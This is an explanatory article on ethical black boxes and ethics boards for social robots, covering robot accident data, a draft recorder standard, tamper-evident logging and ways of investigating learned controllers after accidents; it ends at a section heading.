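# Ethical black boxes and ethics boards for robots

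## Robot accidents and the two proposals

An ethical black box is a recorder inside a robot that stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, how it moved and what it decided, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The idea comes from aviation. A robot ethics board is a standing group that a company or public authority sets up to advise or rule on which robots to build or allow, and how people may use them. It is most like a research ethics committee, whose approval a study needs before it can begin and whose main purpose is to protect participants.

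*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case to explain the need for a recorder. An elderly woman lives at home with a care robot that fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and keeps her in touch with her family. It should also call for help if she falls or stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and when the paramedics arrive, the robot is wandering around with no apparent aim and has not raised an alarm. An earlier version of the case, in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (Winfield, 2019), includes bruises on her legs consistent with a collision with the robot. She recovers, and her family wants to know whether the robot caused the accident or made it worse, and why it didn't call for help.

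Only the manufacturer could tell them, and they would depend entirely on its goodwill. Even a willing manufacturer might have no answer, because it may have neither equipped the robot to record what happened that afternoon nor set up a procedure for investigating it.

### Robots without fences

Factories have used robots since the 1960s. Industrial robots typically work behind a safety fence or in places where few people go, such as the sea bed. Winfield and colleagues contrast them with social robots, a term they use broadly for any robot that works among people and interacts with them, including care robots, robot toys and automated vehicles.

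They expect accidents to be more likely with social robots than with industrial ones, mostly for mundane reasons. The operator of an industrial robot takes a training course and follows strict safety rules. The user of a care robot may be frail or confused, the user of a robot toy may be a six-year-old, and neither gets much preparation. Engineers also lay out a factory cell to suit the robot, but a social robot has to work in places like living rooms, which are arranged for people and change from day to day.

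*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), which covers tests of robots for places such as public libraries, found few if any safety standards that apply to robots in public spaces. The testers therefore made their own obstacles to test a robot's depth camera. They used stand-ins for a five-year-old child, one upright and one squatting, and a hiking pole that could make someone fall if the robot didn't avoid it. To represent the leg of a charcoal grill, they used a thin chrome pipe, which even safety laser scanners have trouble detecting.

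The harms differ too. A social robot can injure somebody, but it can also lead a lonely user to believe that it cares for them, encourage people to rely on it for things it does badly, or intrude on their privacy and dignity. An injury register does not record these other harms because they are not physical.

The forecast of more accidents per robot is based on how these machines work and who uses them, and the authors had no accident rates to test it against. It still seems plausible. Deaths need not rise at the same rate, though, because a small companion robot cannot crush anyone the way a die-casting arm can.

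### What the accident figures can and cannot tell

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues gathered the counts of robot accidents they could find. A search for "robot" in the accident records of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which go back to 1984, returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. These numbers are small given that the world has more than 2.4 million industrial robots, but the OSHA records must be missing most of the less serious accidents, since about two-thirds of those listed were fatal.

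Even fatal robot accidents are hard to count. The first person killed by a robot is thought to be Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. According to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, the robot arm that struck him kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. Six years later, the US public health agency, CDC (1985), reported another death and called it the first documented robot fatality in the country.

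Layne, of NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. That is 20 fewer than NIOSH's earlier figure, which covered a shorter period. He does not explain the difference, though he gives good reasons to distrust any such total. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and the injury codes had no separate entry for one, so he searched short written descriptions for words like "driverless" and "cobot". He thinks this method may have missed some deaths.

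The newest figures, published in March 2026, cover injuries better but stop at 2020. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injuries to date. One claim involved death benefits, and 85% were for medical care alone or an absence of a week or less, which gives some idea of how much the OSHA list leaves out. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that newer safety standards may partly explain the fall, but they did not measure claims per robot, so the fall alone is little evidence that the standards helped.

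Each claim came with a description of only one to three sentences. In 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in about a third they could not tell whether it had power at the time. OSHA's severe injury reports also lack detail. Suresh and colleagues cite a count of 77 robot incidents in these reports between 2015 and 2022, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of such reports, calls for more structured and detailed accounts.

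Nearly all of this evidence concerns factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. In Ohio, 64 of the 1,076 claims involved a mobile robot and 12 came from health care and social assistance. The typical fatal accident also has no real counterpart in a living room, since in 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. Workers' compensation claims cover only workers, so they leave out accidents in which a robot runs into a care-home resident or a child in a shopping mall.

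There is very little data on robots harming the public, except in surgery. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, compared with more than 1.75 million procedures. Winfield wrote in 2019 that there was "next to no data" for robots that interact directly with people. He and his colleagues knew of one accident, from a newspaper report, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall.

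Volunteers have tried to fill the gap. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by incident reporting in aviation and takes public submissions that editors review. Such a database can contain only incidents that someone noticed and submitted, and companies do not reliably report the rest. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, includes a December 2018 accident in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital. Amazon mentioned no harm from AI in its annual filings before and after the accident, and the incident record does not include the name of the robot's maker.

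Injury registers also leave out near misses, where something relevant to safety failed but nobody was harmed. Airlines routinely investigate near misses, and Winfield points to good evidence that reporting them improves safety. If a care robot's fall detector stopped working for a day and nobody fell, that would be a near miss, but at present it would probably go unnoticed.

### Flight recorders and their cousins in cars

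The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Its successors can use the flight data recorder, or "black box", which automatically collects data on thousands of aspects of a flight. The recorder timestamps each entry and stores the data in a unit designed to survive a crash. Storage is limited, so new data overwrite the oldest, and a flight recorder usually holds 17 to 25 hours of data, according to Winfield and colleagues. Cars have a simpler device, the event data recorder, which may hold as little as 30 seconds.

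In aviation, the recorder serves a safety investigation, which aims to prevent a recurrence and is kept separate from any attempt to find blame or liability. Others may not use the information investigators gather after a major air accident to punish individuals or sue companies. The separation is meant to let people speak more openly, since their words cannot be used against them. Anyone who wants to put similar recorders in robots has to decide whether to adopt this rule as well.

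### A record afterwards, a review beforehand

One proposal is to fit robots with such a recorder. The other is to have reviewers examine a robot, or a plan to use it, before it reaches the public. In the care-robot case, reviewers could have asked before any sale what the robot would do if its fall detector stopped working. A recorder could show afterwards that the detector had stopped, and when.

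Both proposals followed earlier attempts to set out principles for robots. In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, published five Principles of Robotics online. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) lists ten sets of principles for robots and AI up to the end of 2017. Only two are older than the EPSRC's, and one of those is the three laws from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Most of the sets have much in common, including the demand that responsibility stay with the people who design or operate the machine. Winfield and Jirotka object that "principles are not practice" and say they found little evidence of anyone acting on them. With a recorder or a review, people can see whether a company has one.

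Both proposals appear in some form in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February. It passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017). A resolution of this kind is a request to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The Commission may decline, but it must give its reasons.

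The Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded data on every transaction the machine carried out, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". An annex adds that source code, input data and construction details should be available when investigators need them. Recording the logic may be the hard part, because many newer robots use a learned controller, a neural network that turns sensor data into movement without rules a person could read. Winfield and Jirotka consider it more or less impossible to look inside such a network and see why it made a particular decision.

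The Parliament wrote at greater length about review, in a code for research ethics committees annexed to its resolution. Under the code, a committee reviews all research with human participants at its institution, independently of the researchers. Its membership should balance scientific expertise with philosophical, legal or ethical backgrounds and lay views, and should include people who know robotics research. After approval, the institution should monitor a study until it ends. If the study proves unethical, the committee should consider withdrawing approval and the work should stop. Under a model licence, also in the annex, designers must obtain a committee's positive opinion before they test a robot in a real environment or involve people in its development. The resolution also calls for robot ethics committees in hospitals to help with unusual problems in patient care.

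This falls short of an ethics board for products because the annexed code covers only research. Under these texts, a company that has finished its trials would not need a committee's opinion on whether it should sell its care robots.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, of Oxford's computer science department, also proposed a recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), published on 20 July. They wanted robots and autonomous systems to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the robot's internal state. Without it, they argued, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. They coined the name "ethical black box", but the idea was already in print. The European Parliament's *Report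 with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee draft behind the resolution, is dated 27 January, about two months before the conference accepted their paper, and Parliament's own summary of that draft mentions a black box.

The recorder and the board are separate proposals. The closest thing to a link between them is ethical risk assessment, a design-stage review that lists the ethical harms a robot might do and ways to reduce them. Winfield and colleagues call it the "opposite face" of accident investigation because it is meant to keep risks from becoming accidents. But a design team can carry out such an assessment without a board. In their 2018 paper, Winfield and Jirotka combine recorders, risk assessments and ethics boards in a single plan for governing robots, but the board is optional. They ask a company to publish its board's members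 and terms of reference "if it has one".

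## What an ethical black box records

When Winfield and Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017, nobody had settled what it should store. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which discusses robots that reason about ethics, calls for research on which data to record, how often and over what period. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard that lists the data field by field. The paper defines the black box as a system that securely records how a social robot operates, with a date and time on every entry.

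Despite its name, an ethical black box mostly records ordinary engineering data, such as wheel angles and battery levels. Winfield and colleagues call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a social robot into use without one. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, the recorder also logs the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", a part of the software that checks planned actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could see why the robot made a wrong choice. Most robots have no ethical governor, and the 2022 draft has no dedicated field for one.

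### From the robot to the recorder

In simplified form, a robot has sensors, control software that uses the sensor readings to decide what to do, and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that carry out the decision. An ethical black box collects data from all three. For the actuators, it should store both the demand, meaning the movement the software commanded, and the position the part actually reached. If the software commanded an arm to rise by 40 degrees and the joint moved by only 10, an investigator would need both figures to tell that the arm had jammed or met resistance. For decisions, the recorder should ideally store both the decision and the reason for it.

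The recorder receives data from the robot's controller but sends none back, so it has no influence on what the robot does. A recorder that could interfere with the controller might itself cause accidents.

Data flows one way, from the robot to the recorder, but the recorder may still send messages to request it. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021), Winfield describes a test in which the recorder sent the robot a dummy message once per second to request a set of readings. He expected a recorder built into a robot to get data more directly, for instance by reading a shared area of memory, while one on a local server or in the cloud would probably still have to request it.

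Winfield and colleagues would like robots to answer users' questions such as "Why did you just do that?", and a log of past decisions would help. But the robot's control system would then have to read the recorder, which would break the rule. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in a footnote but don't resolve it. A separate copy of the log might avoid it.

Pepper, a humanoid social robot, gives a sense of how much there is to record. It has 25 sensors, including four microphones, two colour cameras and two accelerometers, along with 20 motors, a touch screen on its chest, loudspeakers and WiFi. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues listed what they would expect its recorder to store:

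- compressed camera images, sound from the microphones, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen
- the commands sent to the motors and the sampled positions of the joints, from which an investigator can work out Pepper's pose
- everything Pepper said aloud or displayed
- the battery level and the state of the WiFi and internet connections, checked at intervals
- Pepper's position in the room
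- the high-level decisions of its software

They also wanted spoken commands recorded both as raw audio and as the speech recogniser's text. With only the text, nobody could tell whether the user gave a bad command or Pepper misheard a good one.

Some of the most useful data may come from outside the robot. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020), Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues planned a recorder for a care robot in a smart home. Their provisional list of data includes readings from the home's sensors on where the user is and how she is doing, along with the robot's own estimate of her status. In the case of the woman who collapsed at home, that estimate could show whether the robot missed her fall or noticed it but failed to call for help.

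### The 2022 draft standard

Winfield and colleagues published their draft as a Request for Comments, a label borrowed from the internet's open standards. The draft specifies a software module that can run inside the robot's controller or on another machine connected to it. It does not cover hardware, although the team had earlier wanted a rugged unit that would survive an accident.

Under the draft, a log begins with one "meta data" record that describes the robot. This record must give the robot's name and manufacturer, the name and contact details of a responsible person, and the version of the recorder. The robot's serial number is optional, which seems a mistake, since an investigator may need to know which of several identical robots produced the log.

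A single "data data" record comes next and describes the log itself. It contains the number of entries, the date and time of the oldest and newest, and the place in storage where the next one will go. The remaining entries are "robot data" records, which hold information about the robot's operation. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest of these first, as a flight recorder does.

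The draft includes a sample robot data record for a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Record label | RD | A robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields; "nnn" stands in for the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date on the recorder's clock |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time on the recorder's clock, to the millisecond |
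| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe (eight fields) | 0.23 for sensor 6, 0.15 for sensor 7, 0.05 for the others | Infrared sensor readings |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision code, then the reason |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum for the whole record |

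Sensors 6 and 7 stand out because there was an obstacle on the robot's right, and the robot was turning left to avoid it. The left turn appears only in the draft's explanatory notes. The log itself has the code 0020, and each manufacturer or operator decides what its codes mean, so an investigator would also need the list of codes. The wheel angles don't show the turn either, because one pair of angles gives only the wheels' positions at that moment. To work out how the wheels were moving, the investigator would have to compare this record with the ones before and after it.

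The sample also breaks the draft's rules. It omits the robot's clock time, a mandatory field that lets investigators correct for any difference between the robot's clock and the recorder's. The infrared readings have decimals where the format allows only whole numbers, and the WiFi signal strength is 255 on a scale that ends at 99. In a longer sample log, a user's "Run" command carries the same time stamp as the "Halt" command eight records earlier. Such errors are forgivable in a first draft, but programmers often copy examples, and a repeated time stamp could badly mislead an investigator about the order of two commands.

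### How often, and for how long

Winfield and colleagues suggest recording different data at different rates. Movements and short-range sensor readings change quickly, so the default might be one record every 2 seconds. The recorder might save camera images every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. It would log irregular events, such as a user's command and the robot's reply, when they happen. Their longer sample log covers 23 seconds of a small robot's operation in 17 robot data records, of which 12 hold wheel and sensor data, three hold images and two hold commands.

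Images take up nearly all the space. Each one in the sample log has 307,200 bytes, and one every 10 seconds makes 8,640 a day:

8,640 × 307,200 bytes = 2,654,208,000 bytes, or about 2.65 GB a day

The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which needs two characters for every byte, so the real total is about 5.3 GB a day. A 32 GB memory card would hold about six days of images from one camera, or three days from both of Pepper's. The card may last longer than this, because the figure of 307,200 equals one byte for each pixel of a 640 × 480 picture, but the field is meant for JPEG files, which are normally a good deal smaller.

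Movement data take up much less space than images. A record like the one in the table has a little over 200 characters, so recording one every 2 seconds produces roughly 9 MB a day, and the same card could hold about nine years of them. But the draft puts images and movements in the same queue, so new images push out old movement records after about six days. A recorder with a separate store for each would keep the movement data far longer with almost no drawback.

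Sound could take up as much space as pictures. The draft allows for uncompressed audio clips but doesn't suggest a rate for them. One microphone recording all day at a typical quality for speech recognition (16,000 samples a second, two bytes each) would need about 5.5 GB in the draft's encoding.

Six days is much longer than a flight recorder keeps its data. It would be enough for a fall that a neighbour discovers the same afternoon, but too short for a harm that develops over months, such as a lonely user's growing dependence on a robot. The draft also has no procedure for freezing the log after an accident. If the family left the robot switched on during a dispute with the manufacturer, the recorder would eventually overwrite the evidence.

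### What a compliant recorder could miss

The biggest weakness of the draft is that so few fields are mandatory. The decision, sensor and actuator fields in a robot data record are all optional. Taken literally, the draft would let a manufacturer comply with a log in which every robot data record contained its own size, the date, two clock times and a checksum, but nothing about what the robot did. Winfield and colleagues can't have intended this, because they write in the same paper that the recorder needs data from the sensors, the actuators and the decision-making software.

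Some flexibility makes sense because a robot without a camera can't record images. A better rule would make a field mandatory whenever the robot has the relevant part. Every robot the draft covers makes decisions, so the decision code could be mandatory for all of them, even if robots with learned controllers had to leave the reason blank.

The draft also lacks standard fields for some of the data the team had earlier wanted, including the robot's position in the room, which was on the Pepper list, and the robot's estimate of its user's condition. Manufacturers can add up to 99 fields of their own for such data, but investigators then have to learn each manufacturer's format, which a standard is supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing the fields is hard, though. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for building AI systems, describes designing an ethical black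 box as challenging because someone has to identify the right things to measure. The catalogue's version would record the operator's behaviour as well as the machine's, with a location for every entry.

A robot that moves at half a metre per second travels a metre in the 2 seconds between records, so it could hit someone's leg and back away without leaving a reading from the moment of contact. If the bump pressed a touch sensor for a tenth of a second, the recorder would have about a one in twenty chance of catching it. An investigator might find indirect signs, such as a wheel that had turned less than the software ordered, but only if the manufacturer had chosen to log both the demands sent to the wheel and its actual positions.

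Limited storage does not justify such a long interval. Fifty movement records a second would take up about 0.9 GB a day, less than a fifth of the space for images from one camera. A busy controller might not be able to supply data that fast, and writing so often would wear out some kinds of memory sooner. A less demanding fix would be to treat a collision as an irregular event, like a user's command, and record it the moment a sensor detects it. The draft does not forbid this, but its only examples of such events are commands and replies.

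### Detecting changes to the log

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder calculates from the rest of the record. Anyone who reads the log later can repeat the calculation. If a fault has altered even one character, the new result will almost certainly differ from the stored checksum.

The draft describes this code in three incompatible ways. The code has four characters in the general layout of a record and eight hexadecimal characters (32 bits) in the detailed tables. The notes specify a 64-bit function "to be determined", whose result would need 16 hexadecimal characters. Any of these lengths would catch most accidental damage, but if two teams followed different parts of the draft, neither team's software could check the other's logs.

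A more serious problem is that the function is non-cryptographic. Such functions are fast and good at catching random errors, but they don't protect the log against deliberate changes. Someone could delete "obstacle detected" from the sample record, run the same public function on the edited version and store the new checksum, and the record would pass the check. This part of the draft therefore doesn't meet the definition of the device, which includes secure recording.

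A standard remedy is a chain of cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short code, and it is not feasible in practice to find different data that give the same code. In a chain, the recorder calculates the code for each record from that record together with the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous code and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 500, its code and every later code change. Removing a record or swapping two has the same effect.

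A person who controls the whole log can defeat the chain by editing record 500 and recalculating every code after it. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the recorder has to send its latest code regularly to somebody else, such as an insurer or a regulator. Investigators can then compare the log with the outside copy, which a rewritten chain will not match. The outside party needs only the code, which is 64 hexadecimal characters long for SHA-256, and never sees recorded data such as images from inside a home. When the recorder overwrites its oldest records, the start of the chain is lost, but investigators can still check the remaining records if each one also stores the code of the one before it.

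Even a well-kept chain can show only that a log has changed, not whether the robot's software supplied false data. It can't recover data that the manufacturer chose not to log, and changes to records added since the last outside copy may go unnoticed. It also can't stop anyone from destroying the recorder or refusing to hand it over.

### Prototypes and later versions

The first prototypes predate the draft. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes starting work on one for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot that researchers and students use. He wanted a module that could be adapted to any robot, so he kept the robot-specific parts separate: the list of data to record and the function that fetches them. His list for the e-puck covered two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery and a decision code, and he planned to include an optional reason, such as "avoid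 obstacle right".

A month later he tested the module on a simulated e-puck, because a lockdown kept him from the robots in his laboratory. The simulated robot followed a black line on the floor and steered around a potted plant and an obstacle made of three cylinders. Once per second the recorder received 16 numbers: the robot's time, two wheel angles, two motor commands, three line-sensor readings and eight infrared readings.

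The log did not include the decision code. The robot had two behaviours, following the line and following a wall, and anyone reading the log would have to infer which one was active from the sensor and motor data. This is manageable with two behaviours in a simulation, but would be much harder with a care robot that has dozens. The test showed that the recorder could fetch and display a robot's readings. Logging decisions, which is harder, was left for later.

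The team also built a recorder for MiRo, an animal-like companion robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Others followed for mock accidents, and RoboTIPS (2025), the research project behind the recorder, reports using one with a Pepper robot in July 2022. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the newest design, which logs 12 values once per second from a powered suit for the arms, including the decision signals for the elbow motors. The trial led to a recommendation that recorders also log a regular "heartbeat" to show that the robot is switched on and working.

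*EBBHRD*, which outlines a related project at the Oxford Robotics Institute, proposes a system to log and analyse dialogue between people and robots, taking account of the speaker's age, gender and regional dialect. Unlike a record of wheel angles, such a log could help explain why a robot kept misunderstanding a particular user. The outline gives no results.

The draft standard has developed more slowly than the prototypes. In May 2022 Winfield called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised to publish extended versions. He and his colleagues presented it to robotics experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary group's roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. When they described the exoskeleton recorder in November 2024, they still cited the 2022 draft.

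## The argument for fitting every robot with a recorder, and the objections

In *The case for an ethical black box* and later papers, Winfield and Jirotka gave their reasons for fitting every robot with a recorder. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Robots will have accidents.
2. Without a record of what the robot sensed, did and decided, investigators cannot find the cause.
3. Finding the cause helps to prevent the next accident and to establish who is responsible.
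4. Without that transparency, the public will not trust robots.
5. It is therefore irresponsible to put a robot into use without a recorder.

Even if the claim about trust is false, the conclusion might still stand, because preventing accidents is by itself a good reason to fit recorders. But the argument does not show that a recorder does more good than harm, and the likely harm is that it would store pictures and sound from people's homes.

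### Accidents will happen, but not to every robot

According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, any system that operates in the real world will eventually malfunction. If a company puts thousands of care robots into homes, some accidents are almost certain, even if most of the robots never have one.

That doesn't show that every robot needs a recorder. A light toy that rolls across a carpet will malfunction too, and hardly anyone will need to know why. Winfield and Jirotka first wanted recorders in all robots and autonomous systems, while the 2022 draft standard covers only social robots. They could reply that toys can do psychological harm and that a recorder can be a small piece of software. That reply justifies a recorder in a toy that talks to a six-year-old, because her parents may want to know what it said to her, but not in a toy that only rolls.

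### What investigators can find without a recorder

Jirotka, writing for the Bavarian research institute bidt, says that without a recorder it is "more or less impossible" to find out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why. This is too strong as a claim about all robot accidents. Winfield and colleagues themselves cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. The study identified inadequate safeguarding as a significant cause and found that only about 20% of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic running. Investigators can learn such facts without a recorder, by inspecting the fence and asking what the worker was doing.

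Jirotka's claim is more convincing when the cause lies in the robot's software or data. Winfield and colleagues imagine an investigation of the care robot that failed to call for help. A paramedic could say that the robot was moving aimlessly, but only the recorder showed that it kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which its fall detector needed. The recorder also showed that the camera data were faulty, but the investigators needed the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, to explain why.

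The people who propose the recorder also wrote this story, so it illustrates their claim but doesn't test it. It does support a weaker claim than "impossible", namely that some accidents can't be explained without a record and that the record will seldom be enough. Winfield and Jirotka took the same position in 2018, writing that a recorder would greatly help investigators discover why a robot made a decision but would not guarantee that they could.

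### Recording a decision and explaining it

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* makes the much bolder claim that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision" if the recorder stores the robot's ethical reasoning.

If a robot follows explicit rules, its recorder can log the reason for each decision. Suppose the small wheeled robot in the draft standard has a rule to turn left and log "obstacle detected" whenever a sensor on its right reads above 0.1. The log entry then reflects the condition that caused the turn, and an investigator can check the readings, 0.23 and 0.15, to confirm that the rule applied. A dirty sensor could produce the same entry when there was no obstacle, but the log would still explain the decision.

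A learned controller produces no such reason for the recorder to log. In one type, the vision-language-action model, the network turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. It may steer around a chair without running a line of code that means "obstacle detected". The recorder can store the images and the motor commands, but the reason field stays blank unless the developer adds a second program to fill it in, and its entries would be guesses about why the network acted as it did.

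*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also notes that a complex network may weigh a million features of its input, and nobody could read an account of them all. Any explanation that people can follow must therefore be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". This is consistent with the promise of "exactly why" only if the promise is limited to robots that reason by explicit rules.

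Winfield and Jirotka suggested in 2018 that developers could avoid the problem by not using neural networks. Few developers are likely to take that advice now that learned controllers do so well on standard object-handling tests.

### Replaying the moment of the accident

Investigators can learn a lot about a learned controller's actions even without a stated reason for them. Apart from any random numbers it uses, a trained network is a fixed calculation, so the same inputs and the same version of the model should produce practically the same movements. Investigators could rerun the controller on the stored images from the moment a robot drove into a glass door, then edit out the glare and run it again. If the controller now stops the robot, the glare kept it from stopping the first time. This works only over a short stretch, because once the robot moves differently, the stored images no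 longer match what it would have seen, and investigators need a simulator.

The draft standard's default log could not support a replay. It might hold one compressed image every 10 seconds, while a controller may use several images a second. It also has no field for the version of the control software, and even the robot's version number is optional. After a few updates, investigators might not know which model was running on the day of the accident. A version number takes up a few bytes, so the standard should require it. Developers should also keep a copy of every model they release.

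The images are harder to store. At ten a second and the size in the draft's sample log, they would fill about 265 GB a day for each camera. The last ten minutes would need only about 1.8 GB, so a recorder could keep those in full and earlier periods in less detail. But it would have to save the full recording when something went wrong, and a robot that failed to detect a fall would not trigger this. Saving the recording after any loud noise or lost connection would help.

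### Reading the network itself

Winfield and Jirotka's view of neural networks as impenetrable now looks too pessimistic. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe a method for partly interpreting a robot controller's internal numbers. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split those numbers into "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then match the features to a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl", and keep a match only if it also holds in attempts by the robot that were not used to choose it.

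In one example, a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the method reports an early decision to close. This is about as close as a learned controller gets to producing a record such as "obstacle detected".

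The researchers also tested whether the controller uses these features by forcing them on one at a time in a model called OpenVLA and watching how the arm moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the arm moved the expected way in 92–100% of steps with the feature forced on, compared with 0–25% without it. So at least some of the labels describe features that affect how the robot moves.

An investigator should still treat the output as a lead. The concepts come from a list that people wrote in advance for handling objects, so a cause that isn't on the list gets no name. Experts also disagree about how general the features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier team found at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA, while the rest responded to a narrow set of scenes or attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the way that team built and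 named its features. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this area "significantly underexplored". Results also may not carry over from one robot to another, since *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that similar concepts are hard to compare across models.

Investigators could apply such methods after an accident, because replaying the model regenerates its internal numbers. They would again need the full inputs and the right version of the model.

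### From cause to prevention

Finding the cause of an accident helps prevent others only if somebody acts on it. The imaginary investigators recommend a backup link in case the robot's WiFi fails. If the manufacturer agrees, it can change the design of every robot it makes, but its competitors will learn of the fault only if it shares the report. Winfield and colleagues hope robot makers will adopt aviation's motto that anybody's accident is everybody's accident.

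If a robot has a learned controller, the developer may be able to fix a fault without understanding it, by retraining the network on more examples. Preventing a fault then depends less on explaining it, but the recorder remains just as useful, because the developer needs the recorded inputs to build the new examples and to check that a later version hasn't brought the fault back.

### Learning and blame

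A log can show what a robot did, but it can't establish who was responsible. The cleaner damaged the sensors, but the retirement complex had told her to disinfect the robot, and perhaps the manufacturer never warned against it. The log might even lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which people who work with an automated system take the blame for failures they could not fully control. A recorder stores the user's commands in plain words, but if the robot has a learned controller, the record of its actions may be only joint angles, with no reasons attached. The user's mistake will then be much easier to see than a fault in the robot.

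The proposal also has two aims that conflict. The Responsible Technology Institute says the recorder will ensure accountability and let manufacturers learn from errors. Aviation separates these aims and shields safety investigators' evidence from use in punishment or lawsuits. If the same rule applied strictly to robots, the family of an injured woman could lose the only good evidence against the manufacturer. Without the rule, a manufacturer has a reason to log as little as possible, and the draft standard would let it leave out nearly everything useful.

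A partial answer is to protect what people tell safety investigators, but let both courts and investigators use the robot's raw log. An engineer may speak less openly if her words could end up in court, but a wheel sensor gives the same reading whoever will see it. The manufacturer would still decide what to log, so this works only if someone else sets the minimum.

### Does a recorder make people trust robots?

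The claim about public trust is supported mainly by the example of aviation. Winfield and Jirotka argue that people trust airliners partly because of tough certification and public accident investigations. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the recorder itself adds to that trust.

People were fairly positive about robots before anyone had proposed the ethical black box by name. Winfield and Jirotka cite Eurobarometer surveys, which poll people across the EU, in which 70% had a positive view in 2012 and 64% in 2014. In the later survey, 82% of people with experience of robots had a positive view, compared with 60% of the rest. That gap may arise partly because people who already like robots are more likely to use them. Someone can also have a favourable opinion of robots without trusting one to look after a parent.

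In the most relevant survey, reported in *I can do anything with my AV data* (2024), Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues questioned 317 people in the UK in 2022 about data recorders in self-driving vehicles. Of these, 95% thought the vehicles should be able to record data that insurers could use to investigate accidents, and 87% wanted the data to be available to an independent body, such as one for safety. The researchers, who include Jirotka, conclude that people will give up some privacy if the data make vehicles safer.

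This is good evidence that people approve of recorders, but it doesn't show that they trust the machines, since a person can want a recorder in a self-driving car because she doesn't trust the car. The results are also a problem for anyone who wants to shield the log from lawsuits, because pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders were willing to be filmed but expected investigators to use the data to decide liability.

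Visible recording may also put people off. *To smile or not to smile* describes an online experiment with two delivery robots, one of which had an expressive head with a visible camera. Participants rated that robot as warmer and more competent but worried more about stored data. The robots differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence of the camera's effect.

A better test would be to tell a random half of a care robot's users that it has a recorder, then compare how willing each half is to rely on it. None of these studies did that. Greater willingness to rely on the robot would not be entirely good, since Winfield and colleagues count over-trust among the harms a social robot can do. The argument for recorders is stronger if it rests on safety rather than trust.

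### A care robot in the bedroom

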